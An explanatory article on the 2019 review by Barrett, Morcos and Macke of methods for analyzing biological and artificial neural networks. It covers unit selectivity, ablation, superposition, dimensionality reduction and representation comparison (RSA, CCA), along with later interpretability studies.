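# Barrett, Morcos and Macke on analyzing biological and artificial neural networks

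## What the review argued

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2019), by David Barrett, Ari Morcos and Jakob Macke, is a review article in the journal *Current Opinion in Neurobiology*. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers both try to work out what a large network of simple elements computes, the former in brains and the latter in the artificial neural networks they build. The review mainly argues that the two fields can use each other's methods. Methods that neuroscientists devised for living neurons can help explain artificial networks, and neuroscientists can in turn use newer methods from deep learning.

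Barrett and Morcos contributed equally to the review, which they wrote while at DeepMind, the AI laboratory in London. Morcos had moved to Facebook's AI research group by the time they posted the preprint at the end of October 2018. Macke worked at the Technical University of Munich. The journal put the final version online in February 2019.

The subtitle, "challenges with opportunities for synergy?", echoes an older paper cited in the review, with a question mark added. In *Analyzing receptive fields, classification images and functional images*, Victor (2005) looked at several kinds of experiment that relate something with very many dimensions, such as an image, to something with a few possible values, such as whether a neuron fired. The usual analysis in all of them was to average the images that went with a spike, average the images that did not, and subtract one average from the other.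 Specialists in each area had found better methods, but those methods rarely spread to neighbouring areas. Barrett and colleagues make a similar case about the analysis of biological and artificial neural networks.

### Networks, units and representations

A deep neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of many units. A unit takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (one common choice replaces negative values with zero). The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

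$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Training sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. AlexNet, which showed the potential of this approach for recognizing objects in images, has 8 layers and 60 million adjustable parameters. It is a convolutional network, meaning it applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Researchers often treat the whole grid of outputs from one such set, called a feature map, as a single unit.

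Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 images and records the activations of a layer with 500 units. The layer's representation of those images is a table with 1,000 rows and 500 columns. Each column holds one unit's responses, and each row describes one image as a point in a 500-dimensional space. Some methods examine one column at a time to find out what that unit does, while others analyze the whole table. A neuroscientist can make the same kind of table for a brain area, with neurons as the columns, but most of the area's neurons will be missing from it.

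A network generalizes if it gives correct answers for inputs it was not trained on, and memorizes if it has only stored the answers to the training examples. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes particular photographs of a dog but fails on new photographs of the same dog.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the true labels of their training images with random ones, so that networks could only memorize them. Standard networks still reached zero error on the training images, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On new images they did no better than chance. Researchers can therefore easily make two networks of the same design, trained on the same images, of which only the one given true labels has learned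 something general. An analysis method that cannot distinguish between them is probably missing something important.

Later work refined the distinction. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the information a model holds about its dataset from the information it holds about the process that produced the data. They estimate that GPT-type language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the training data grows, these models memorize until that capacity is full, and then memorization falls as they begin to generalize. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks can memorize the same random labels through many different solutions, which agree on the training images but differ substantially on unseen ones.

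### What the authors brought to it

Barrett, Morcos and Macke had all studied populations of neurons, and their earlier results gave them reasons to distrust explanations based on single neurons.

Morcos took his doctorate in neurobiology at Harvard and, according to the notes to his Datacast podcast interview, met people from DeepMind by chance at a machine-learning conference in 2015. In *History-dependent variability in population dynamics during evidence accumulation in cortex*, Morcos and Harvey (2016) studied the posterior parietal cortex of mice gathering evidence for a choice in a virtual maze. A common type of model has one group of neurons for each option, and the groups compete until one wins. Morcos and Harvey found that activity moved quickly between different sets of neurons, and that each cue changed the likely sequence of patterns for seconds afterwards. The same amount of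 accumulated evidence could go with several distinguishable patterns, depending on earlier events. The running total of evidence could therefore arise from the dynamics of the population, without dedicated groups competing.

Barrett came from theory. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, asked how brains keep working when neurons die. Their simplest case has two neurons that represent a signal $x$ as the sum of their firing rates, $r_1 + r_2$. If both fire at 150 spikes per second, the sum is 300. Take one away and the sum drops to 150, unless something adjusts. The authors propose that the circuit itself adjusts, and they define the best adjustment with a cost:

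$$E = (x - r_1 - r_2)^2 + \beta\,(r_1^2 + r_2^2)$$

The first term penalizes error and the second penalizes firing. With both neurons active, the cost is lowest when each fires at $x/(2+\beta)$, which is about half the signal if $\beta$ is small. With $r_1$ fixed at zero, the minimum moves to $r_2 = x/(1+\beta)$, or nearly the whole signal, so the remaining neuron about doubles its rate.

This requires no relearning. The two neurons inhibit each other, so when one dies, the other receives less inhibition. In a larger simulation with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, the signal stayed intact after the authors removed three quarters of each group. They call the limit of this compensation the recovery boundary. A network of 32 neurons carrying two signals was unharmed by the loss of one selected quarter, but after losing a selected half, it failed to represent one signal part of the time.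 Random losses were much easier to absorb. This compensation makes it hard to find out what a neuron does by silencing it. If nothing changes, the neuron may have been irrelevant, or the rest of the circuit may have compensated.

Macke's contribution was statistical. *Empirical models of spiking in neural populations* (Macke, Buesing and colleagues, 2011) compared two explanations for correlated firing among neurons in a patch of cortex. In the first, the recorded neurons influence each other directly, while in the second, a few hidden variables that change smoothly over time drive the whole group. The hidden-variable model fitted cortical recordings better and reproduced their correlations over time more accurately. Macke and colleagues had expected this, partly because a typical recording captures only a very small fraction of the local population.

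### Four families of method

The review sorts the tools into four families. Receptive-field analysis looks for the stimulus that makes a single neuron or unit respond most. Ablation silences neurons or units and measures how much worse the network performs. Dimensionality reduction looks for a few directions that capture most of a large population's activity. Comparison methods, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), measure how alike two representations are, whether they come from two layers, two networks, or a network and a brain.

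Some of this exchange between the fields drew little notice. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a layer's activations, have become a core method for studying artificial networks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established method in brain imaging.

### Three obstacles

The most obvious obstacle to sharing methods between the two fields is that researchers have much less access to a brain than to an artificial network. In an artificial network, they can record every unit's response to any input, read every weight, silence any unit exactly, and look up every example used in training. They can usually also compute gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would change the output. Many deep-learning methods need at least one of these capabilities. At the time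 of the review, neuroscientists could record hundreds of neurons at once, but their measurements were sparse, noisy and liable to drift.

The two kinds of network also differ in mechanism. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how each weight should change. It is doubtful that brains do this, though Barrett and colleagues cite attempts to find a biologically realistic version. Neurons communicate in spikes, while the units in these artificial networks pass on plain numbers. Brains must use energy very sparingly, while artificial networks must fit into computer memory. The review leaves open whether the two arrive at similar representations despite these differences. If they do not, a method that is informative about one could be useless for the other.

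The remaining obstacle is that researchers do not fully understand artificial networks either, even with complete access and much simpler components. Poor access and different mechanisms make it hard to move a method from one field to the other, but the poor understanding of artificial networks is evidence about what neuroscientists could learn with ideal experimental tools. Researchers who study artificial networks have, in effect, a complete wiring diagram, perfect recordings and unlimited experiments, and those have not been enough. Barrett, Morcos and Macke conclude that better experimental tools are "necessary, but not sufficient", and that neuroscience will also need powerful methods of analysis and, in the end, quantitative theories.

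Barrett, Morcos and Macke expect brains to be harder to understand than artificial networks because brains are more complicated, but they don't demonstrate this. They are also vague about what would count as understanding a network. But their main point, that data alone does not explain a computation, has held up well. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, yet understanding "remains primitive". They attribute the difficulty to complexity, since nothing about the learning process is hidden. They are still optimistic, and see the beginnings of a theory in simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly and in simple laws that predict performance.

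*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that decades-old frameworks can explain much of the supposedly strange behaviour of deep networks. For example, simple linear models also show benign overfitting, where a model fits even the noise in its training data and still predicts well. This is a real objection to treating generalization as a complete mystery, but it does less to answer the review's question, because an explanation of why a network generalizes may not explain what its layers compute.

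### What the fields could exchange

Methods that need only recordings of activity are the easiest for neuroscience and deep learning to share. The authors' main example is CCA, which neuroscientists could use unmodified to check whether the same neurons behave consistently over time, or to compare brain regions or animals. Neuroscientists have in turn built versions of dimensionality reduction that tolerate missing data, combine separate recordings and suit the statistics of spikes.

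Methods that rely on gradients need more work before experimenters can use them on animals. The review illustrates this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. Most algorithms for finding such inputs use the classifier's inner workings, but a newer "black-box" variant needs only its outputs for given inputs. An experimenter could in principle use that variant on an animal, if it could cope with few and noisy measurements.

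Researchers can also try a new analysis technique first on an artificial network that performs a complex sensory task, where every experiment is easy to run and exact. Deep learning provides tools for studying the brain as well. A trained network can speed up Bayesian inference, which is used here to work out which settings of a detailed neural model are plausible given the data. Macke co-wrote some of the work the review cites for this.

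Barrett, Morcos and Macke also suggest that neuroscience adopt shared benchmarks, as machine learning has, because progress in neuroscience is often hard to quantify. The journal version cites Brain-Score, a then-new benchmark that ranks object-recognition networks by how brain-like they are.

Many features of artificial networks arise from one simple principle, the optimization of a loss. In their most ambitious proposal, Barrett, Morcos and Macke suggest that similar principles may account for many features of brains.

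### How far the warnings go

Barrett, Morcos and Macke mostly discuss obstacles to moving methods between fields. They spend much less time on whether the methods give true answers. They do note that some receptive fields have no meaningful description. They also note that in recurrent networks, where activity feeds back into the same units, the feedback can amplify or shrink one neuron's contribution, which makes it hard to tell which neurons matter. In the preprint, but not the journal version, they also remark that comparing receptive fields is subjective while CCA offers an objective statistical comparison.

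Other papers give sharper warnings, many of which Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, has followed a path much like that of neuroscience and met the same problems of inference. One of their examples is a finding from language models that later components can partly compensate after researchers ablate an earlier one, which closely resembles Barrett's earlier theory. Some of the warnings come from the review's own authors. The review's main evidence on ablation comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), and Morcos later returned to the subject in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, a paper led by Matthew Leavitt.

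## Single units: preferred stimuli, selectivity and ablation

Neuroscientists have traditionally started with one neuron and looked for what makes it fire. A neuron's receptive field is the region of stimulus space that drives it, though researchers also use the term for its preferred stimulus, the one that produces the strongest response. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel won a Nobel Prize for work of this kind on the visual cortex of cats. The simple cells they described in 1959 respond to an edge at one place in the visual field. Receptive fields get larger and more complex further along the visual pathway. Barrett and colleagues give the example of "concept cells" at the far end of the pathway, which respond to one object however it looks in the picture.

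In an artificial network, researchers can compute a preferred stimulus. Activation maximization starts from some image $x$, often random noise, and leaves the network's weights alone. It calculates how the unit's activation $a(x)$ would change with each pixel, then moves all the pixels a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

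After many such steps, the image activates the unit strongly. Researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the image looking natural. In the review's example, an image classifier called VGG-M, units in early layers respond most strongly to edges, those in middle layers to textures, and those in the final layers to object-like images. Neuroscientists had found roughly the same progression in the brain.

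The image that maximizes a unit's response can be a bad guide to what the unit detects. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give an example they credit to Huszár. Suppose a unit detects static, and its activation rises with the image's probability density under Gaussian noise, where each pixel varies independently around mid-gray. The density is highest when every pixel is exactly mid-gray, so activation maximization would produce a plain gray square. Real static practically never looks like that. If the image has 10,000 pixels, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, a typical sample of static lies about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\,\sigma = 100\sigma$ away from the gray square.

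### Measuring selectivity

It is also hard to compare thousands of units by looking at pictures. Morcos and colleagues instead gave each unit a class selectivity score, adapted from similar scores in neuroscience. They averaged the unit's activation over all the test images in each class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean across all the other classes, then

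$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

In a network with ten classes, a unit might have an average activation of 0.9 for cats, 0.8 for dogs and 0.1 for each of the other eight. The mean over the nine non-cat classes is $(0.8 + 8 \times 0.1)/9 \approx 0.18$, so the selectivity is $(0.9 - 0.18)/(0.9 + 0.18) \approx 0.67$. The unit responds almost as strongly to dogs as to cats, but its score makes it look like a fairly good cat detector. A unit with 0.9 for cats and 0.18 for every other class would get the same score.

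Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of information, since a unit that carries a little information about every class scores low. They therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results. The index is also a ratio, so it does not reflect the size of the response. Dividing all of a unit's activations by 100 would leave its score unchanged.

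### Does a selective unit matter?

A unit can respond to one class and still contribute nothing to the network's output, for example if later layers give it almost no weight. Ablation tests a unit's contribution directly. Morcos and colleagues ablated units by fixing their activations at zero for every input. They did this in three networks: a small fully connected one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional one for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer one for a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet).

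They first silenced more and more units in random order. Networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks that had learned from true labels. Their intuition is that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to hit something important. They also trained 200 networks of identical design on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Ablation can therefore help distinguish a memorizing network from a generalizing one using only the training images.

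Morcos and colleagues then compared each unit's selectivity with the damage from removing that unit alone. On MNIST the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Early layers produced almost all of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective feature maps were also no more important than unselective ones. They concluded that methods built around highly selective units, including activation maximization, may be misleading.

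A better predictor of a unit's importance comes from research on pruning, which removes units to make networks smaller. According to the review, the summed absolute value of a unit's weights is one of the best predictors. Morcos and colleagues found that this sum was uncorrelated with selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated with it in the CIFAR-10 network.

An experimenter also has to choose a value to replace the real activation. Zero may be a very unusual value for some units, in which case part of the damage comes from giving the next layer a strange input. A common alternative is the unit's average activation. Morcos and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10 and found that the average did significantly more damage, so they used zero throughout. One possible reason is that their units output zero whenever their input is negative, which makes zero an ordinary value. In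 language models the choice often seems to matter less. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two when ablating sets of neurons, and the accuracy drops correlated at between 0.80 and 0.98, though some differences remained, particularly in two Llama models.

### What an average over classes hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15.

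Every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. The youth hostel loss contributes $23/365 \approx 0.06$ points to that average, and the bedroom loss about 0.04. Even if removing a unit completely destroyed the network's ability to recognize one class, that loss would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Small gains in other classes can make the overall drop even smaller.

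Removing other units also hurt particular classes. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50. Almost any unit will look important if judged by the worst-affected of 365 classes, so a control is essential. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's coordinate system at random and ablated directions in the rotated space, each of which mixes many units. Ablating the real units did more class-specific damage than ablating these random directions.

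The review reports a correlation of about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and its largest class accuracy drop. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as meaning that more selective units cause larger losses, so they evidently count a loss of accuracy as a negative change. The −0.428 from CIFAR-10 means the opposite, because damage is positive in that analysis. Zhou and colleagues call selectivity a reasonably good predictor of damage to individual classes. The review calls the correlation "relatively weak", which seems fairer for a value of this size: some selective units were critical for a class, and many were unimportant.

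The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. But their results weaken the broader suggestion that selective units are a distraction, because the bed unit helps explain how the network recognizes bedrooms.

### Redundancy, and a way around it

Removing one unit at a time works badly when several units do the same job. If two units both detect beds, silencing either one may change nothing, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that detecting beds is unimportant. Dropout, a common training technique that silences a random fraction of units at each step, can encourage this duplication. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout withstood ablation up to about that fraction, but beyond it, those trained on random labels deteriorated quickly. They suggest that a network can make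 just enough copies of its information to survive dropout.

The rest of the network may also adjust to the damage, as in Barrett's earlier theory of neuron loss. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports a form of this self-repair in some models, where later layers recover from disturbances to earlier layers.

Silencing groups of units helps when units are redundant. Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments by Amjad and colleagues in which removing single units made selectivity look unimportant, but removing several together made it look mildly beneficial. However, ablation only shows what happens when a network loses a unit that was present throughout training, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

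To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added selectivity to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. The second contains $\mu_{SI}$, the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ pushes selectivity down and a positive one pushes it up. The average excludes the output layer, which has to be selective to distinguish the classes.

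Reducing selectivity did surprisingly little harm. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, $\alpha = -1$ cut mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. A 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% of its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested on Tiny ImageNet, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy fell to about 25%.

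The network could have moved its selectivity from single units to combinations of units, which the index does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this using CCA, which is unaffected by rotating the representation in this way, and found that the low-selectivity networks had different representations from ordinary ones. They also searched for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum fell too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed, so networks may still need selective directions close to the output.

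These experiments show that an image classifier can work with much less class selectivity. An ordinary classifier may still use its selective units, though, since a network trained with the extra term may have found a different solution.

They also leave open why networks learn selective units at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked a 50-layer network as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few epochs in all but the last part of the network. Suppressing selectivity from the start of training did lasting harm to accuracy, while suppressing it equally strongly from the end of the first epoch or later made little difference.

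Selective units in the early and middle layers may be left over from a stage when the network depended on them more. Even then, though, silencing the most selective units in those layers did less damage than silencing random ones. The reverse was true only in the last part of the network. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the layers start out behaving almost linearly and together take a crude shortcut to the answer, but they leave open how early selectivity helps later learning.

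### From units to directions

The work so far treats the single unit as the natural part to study. Many researchers on language models have given this up, largely because of superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units. It does this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Two units, for instance, can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

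$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

When only the first feature is present, the activations are $(1, 0)$. Their projection onto $d_1$ is 1, and their projection onto $d_2$ or $d_3$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, which a later unit can set to zero. The scheme fails if all three features are present because the activations cancel, so it suits features that rarely occur together. Each unit helps represent several features, and its preferred stimulus would describe each of them only partly.

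A sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding such directions, is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each input. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applied one to GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences where the model has to supply the right one of two names. The study picked out features that responded selectively to a particular name and ablated them. Removing one lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) when the feature's name was the answer, and had essentially no effect otherwise. The model still got 98.4% of its answers right with the top five features removed. Much like ablating the bed unit, this had a specific effect that barely changed the overall score.

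Ablating a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. For activations $a$ and a direction $d$ of length 1,

$$a' = a - (a \cdot d)\,d$$

Setting a single unit to zero is the special case where $d$ points along that unit's axis. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) compared ablating a unit with ablating a direction in a small language model where, unusually, some units compute explicit logical operations such as "A and not B". One unit distinguished function words like "the" from content words. Silencing it changed the loss by less than 0.001, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. That ratio may overstate the effect, since removing one random direction out of hundreds probably changes the loss very little. Still, the comparison supports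 Oskin's advice to ablate directions when many units share a feature.

### Locating functions in language models

Several recent studies remove sets of neurons from language models and find large, specific effects. Whether they contradict the 2018 result depends on how the researchers chose the neurons. Morcos and colleagues claimed that a unit's *tuning*, meaning what it responds to, is a poor guide to its importance. To test this, researchers have to choose units by tuning and then measure the effect of removing them. Choosing units by their estimated effect on the output doesn't test the claim, because it already selects for importance.

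Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, chose which units to ablate by their tuning. They borrowed a method from brain imaging that finds a region by contrasting two conditions. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they took pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical, and found the 1% of units whose activation differed most between the two. They then set these units to zero and tested the model on new pairs. Across seven models, this lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model.

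This is evidence that tuning can predict importance, but it does not quite refute the original result. Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed units in large groups, which reduces the problem of redundancy, and measured damage on the same phenomenon they had used to choose the units. Their test is therefore closer to Zhou's than to the original one.

A more direct comparison gave the opposite result. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) looked for neurons specific to English, Vietnamese or Chinese in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. It compared an existing method, which chooses neurons by how often they are active on text in each language, with a new one, which traces the model's output backwards to estimate each neuron's contribution. Le and Li silenced the neurons each method chose and, for comparison, the same number of random neurons. The table gives accuracy on a test in the target language.

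| Target language | Nothing silenced | Chosen by activity | Chosen by estimated contribution | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8% | 45.8% | 34.8% | 42.5% |
| Vietnamese | 37.2% | 38.3% | 22.3% | 36.0% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 34.1% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

Silencing neurons chosen by activity did less damage than silencing random ones in all three languages, as the 2018 result would suggest. Silencing those chosen by estimated contribution did far more damage than silencing random ones in English and Vietnamese, but less in Chinese. These neurons were also not very specific to one language, since silencing the "Vietnamese" set lowered the model's English score by more than 10 points.

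The two tuning studies may disagree because they measured different kinds of tuning. Kryvosheieva and colleagues contrasted sentences that differed in exactly the property they later tested. The other study used neurons that were often active on Vietnamese text, which could be responding to almost anything about it, and then tested reading comprehension.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output, so their results are not evidence for or against the 2018 claim. They used attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if a neuron's activation were replaced with its activation on a slightly different problem with a different answer. The estimate is the change in activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, so researchers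 can score all neurons at once. Han and colleagues scored neurons for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

They then swapped in the alternative activations for the top 0.1% of neurons from one task and tested the model on another. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. Neurons for language tasks were the most specific, with a drop of 20.4% on other language tasks and under 0.5% elsewhere. This is evidence that related tasks share important neurons, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have found those neurons from what they respond to.

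Scores for individual neurons may be unreliable even when researchers select neurons by the effect of ablating them. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured how much ablating neurons raised a model's loss on its own written reasoning. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 neurons of the kind studied. Ablating a single neuron typically changed the loss by less than the numerical error of the measurement. When Mishra scored neurons on two separate halves of the data, the two rankings correlated at only 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons.

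Adding up single-neuron scores doesn't reliably predict the effect of ablating a group either. In 90% of the groups of 100 neurons, ablating the whole group made the model worse, although the separate effects of its members added up to an improvement. This is less of a problem for Han and colleagues' method because they ablated large groups. Even in Mishra's small model, 0.1% of the neurons would be about 250.

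Noise this severe also limits how well any property could predict a neuron's measured importance. By the usual correction for unreliable measurements, a property that tracked true importance perfectly would correlate with Mishra's scores at only about $\sqrt{0.059} \approx 0.24$. A weak correlation between selectivity and measured importance would therefore be uninformative. Noise probably doesn't explain the 2018 result, since the CIFAR-10 network had only 2,816 feature maps and each was a much larger part of the network. But anyone repeating that experiment on a language model's neurons would first need to check that the importance scores are reproducible.

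## Comparing whole representations

In a distributed representation, no single unit represents the information on its own, so researchers have to study many units together. They often start by reducing the number of dimensions. In a layer with 500 units, the points that represent the images may all lie close to a surface with far fewer than 500 dimensions. For example, if the activity of two units always rises and falls together, one number describes it almost as well as two.

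Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method of dimensionality reduction, looks for the directions with the most variance. Let $X$ be the table of activations, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. PCA first finds the direction along which the inputs are most spread out:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \|Xw\|^2$$

It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining variance, and so on. If ten directions account for 90% of the variance, ten numbers can describe each image instead of 500, which loses the other 10%.

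Barrett and colleagues cite many studies that found low-dimensional activity in brains. For artificial networks they mostly cite redundancy among parameters, such as a finding that about 5% of a network's parameters are enough to predict most of the others. This is weaker evidence of low-dimensional activity, because a network with redundant parameters could still have high-dimensional activations.

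Low-dimensional structure might be only a convenient summary of a recording, or it might reflect a limit on what the circuit can do. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested which in *Neural constraints on learning*, using a brain-machine interface. Two monkeys moved a cursor to one of eight targets using only the activity of their motor cortex, recorded through 85 to 91 electrodes. Each day the researchers found the ten-dimensional space that best captured how the signals varied together, and mapped it to the cursor's velocity in a way the monkey could use easily.

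The experimenters then changed the mapping from neural activity to cursor movement. After some changes, the monkeys could regain control by linking their usual patterns of activity to new cursor movements. Other changes required patterns outside the ten-dimensional space, with the signals varying together in new ways. The monkeys regained good control after the first kind of change but still performed poorly after the second. When the original mapping returned, they were briefly clumsy after the first kind of change, which suggests real learning, but not after the second.

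The two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first, and the experimenters matched them for how much the tuning at each electrode would have to change. The low-dimensional structure therefore predicted what the monkeys could learn. The review reports that animals "could not adapt" outside this structure, but Sadtler and colleagues say only that the monkeys were less able to adapt within hours, and suggest that several days of practice might help.

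### Three ways to match two tables

Comparing two representations is harder than simplifying one because their units don't correspond. Unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another, even if the networks have the same design. The review describes three methods that don't require matching units. Each takes two tables, $X$ and $Y$, whose columns are units and whose rows are the same inputs in the same order.

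**Linear regression** predicts each column of $X$ from all the columns of $Y$. For a neuron whose responses are the column $x$, the researcher finds the weights $b$ that minimize $\|x - Yb\|^2$ on some of the images, then uses them to predict the neuron's responses to the other images. The result is the fraction of the variance in those responses that is predicted. $Y$ may predict $X$ well even when $X$ predicts $Y$ badly.

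**RSA** compares how each system distinguishes between inputs, without matching columns. For each system, the researcher computes how dissimilar the activity is for every pair of inputs (4,950 pairs for 100 images), often as one minus the correlation between the two patterns. The researcher arranges each system's results in a square matrix, then correlates the two matrices. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) say in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that such a matrix captures which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasizes. If a cat and a dog produce similar activity in both systems, and a car produces very different activity in both, the score will be high regardless of how individual units respond.

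**CCA** looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,s}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\ Ys)$$

It then finds the most strongly correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller table has no directions left. In practice a single calculation gives all the correlations. They are the singular values of

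$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\;\Sigma_{XY}\;\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$$

where $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariances within each table and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the covariance between them. The outer factors rescale each table so that every direction has the same variance. CCA returns a list of correlations between 0 and 1, which researchers usually reduce to one score by averaging.

### What the review drew from them

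The review's main result on brains comes from regression. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT), the highest area of the visual pathway for recognizing objects, and 128 sites in V4, which provides IT's main input. They optimized a network to recognize objects, without using neural data. Its top layer then predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the IT sites, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its intermediate layers best predicted V4.

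A hypothetical model given perfect information about each object's category predicted IT less well than the network did, so the network's match to IT involved more than categories. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* found the same order in another network, where the first half of the layers predicted V4 better and the second half predicted IT better.

Whether visual areas match network layers in order seems to depend on training as well as architecture. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But the two areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained on certain tasks, such as solving jigsaws or finding vanishing points.

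The main result on artificial networks comes from singular vector CCA (SVCCA), a version of CCA that Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017. SVCCA first reduces each table to its largest principal components, then applies CCA and averages the correlations. Raghu and colleagues compared snapshots of a network during training with the finished network and found that the lower layers settled much earlier than the higher ones. Barrett and colleagues explain that this led to a proposal to save computing time by freezing the lower layers one after another while continuing to train the layers that are still changing. SVCCA also showed that two networks of different design had similar early layers but different late ones.

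Averaging treats every direction as equally important. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many CCA directions were still changing well after a network's performance had levelled off. They took these unstable directions to be noise, and replaced the plain average with a weighted one:

$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|$$

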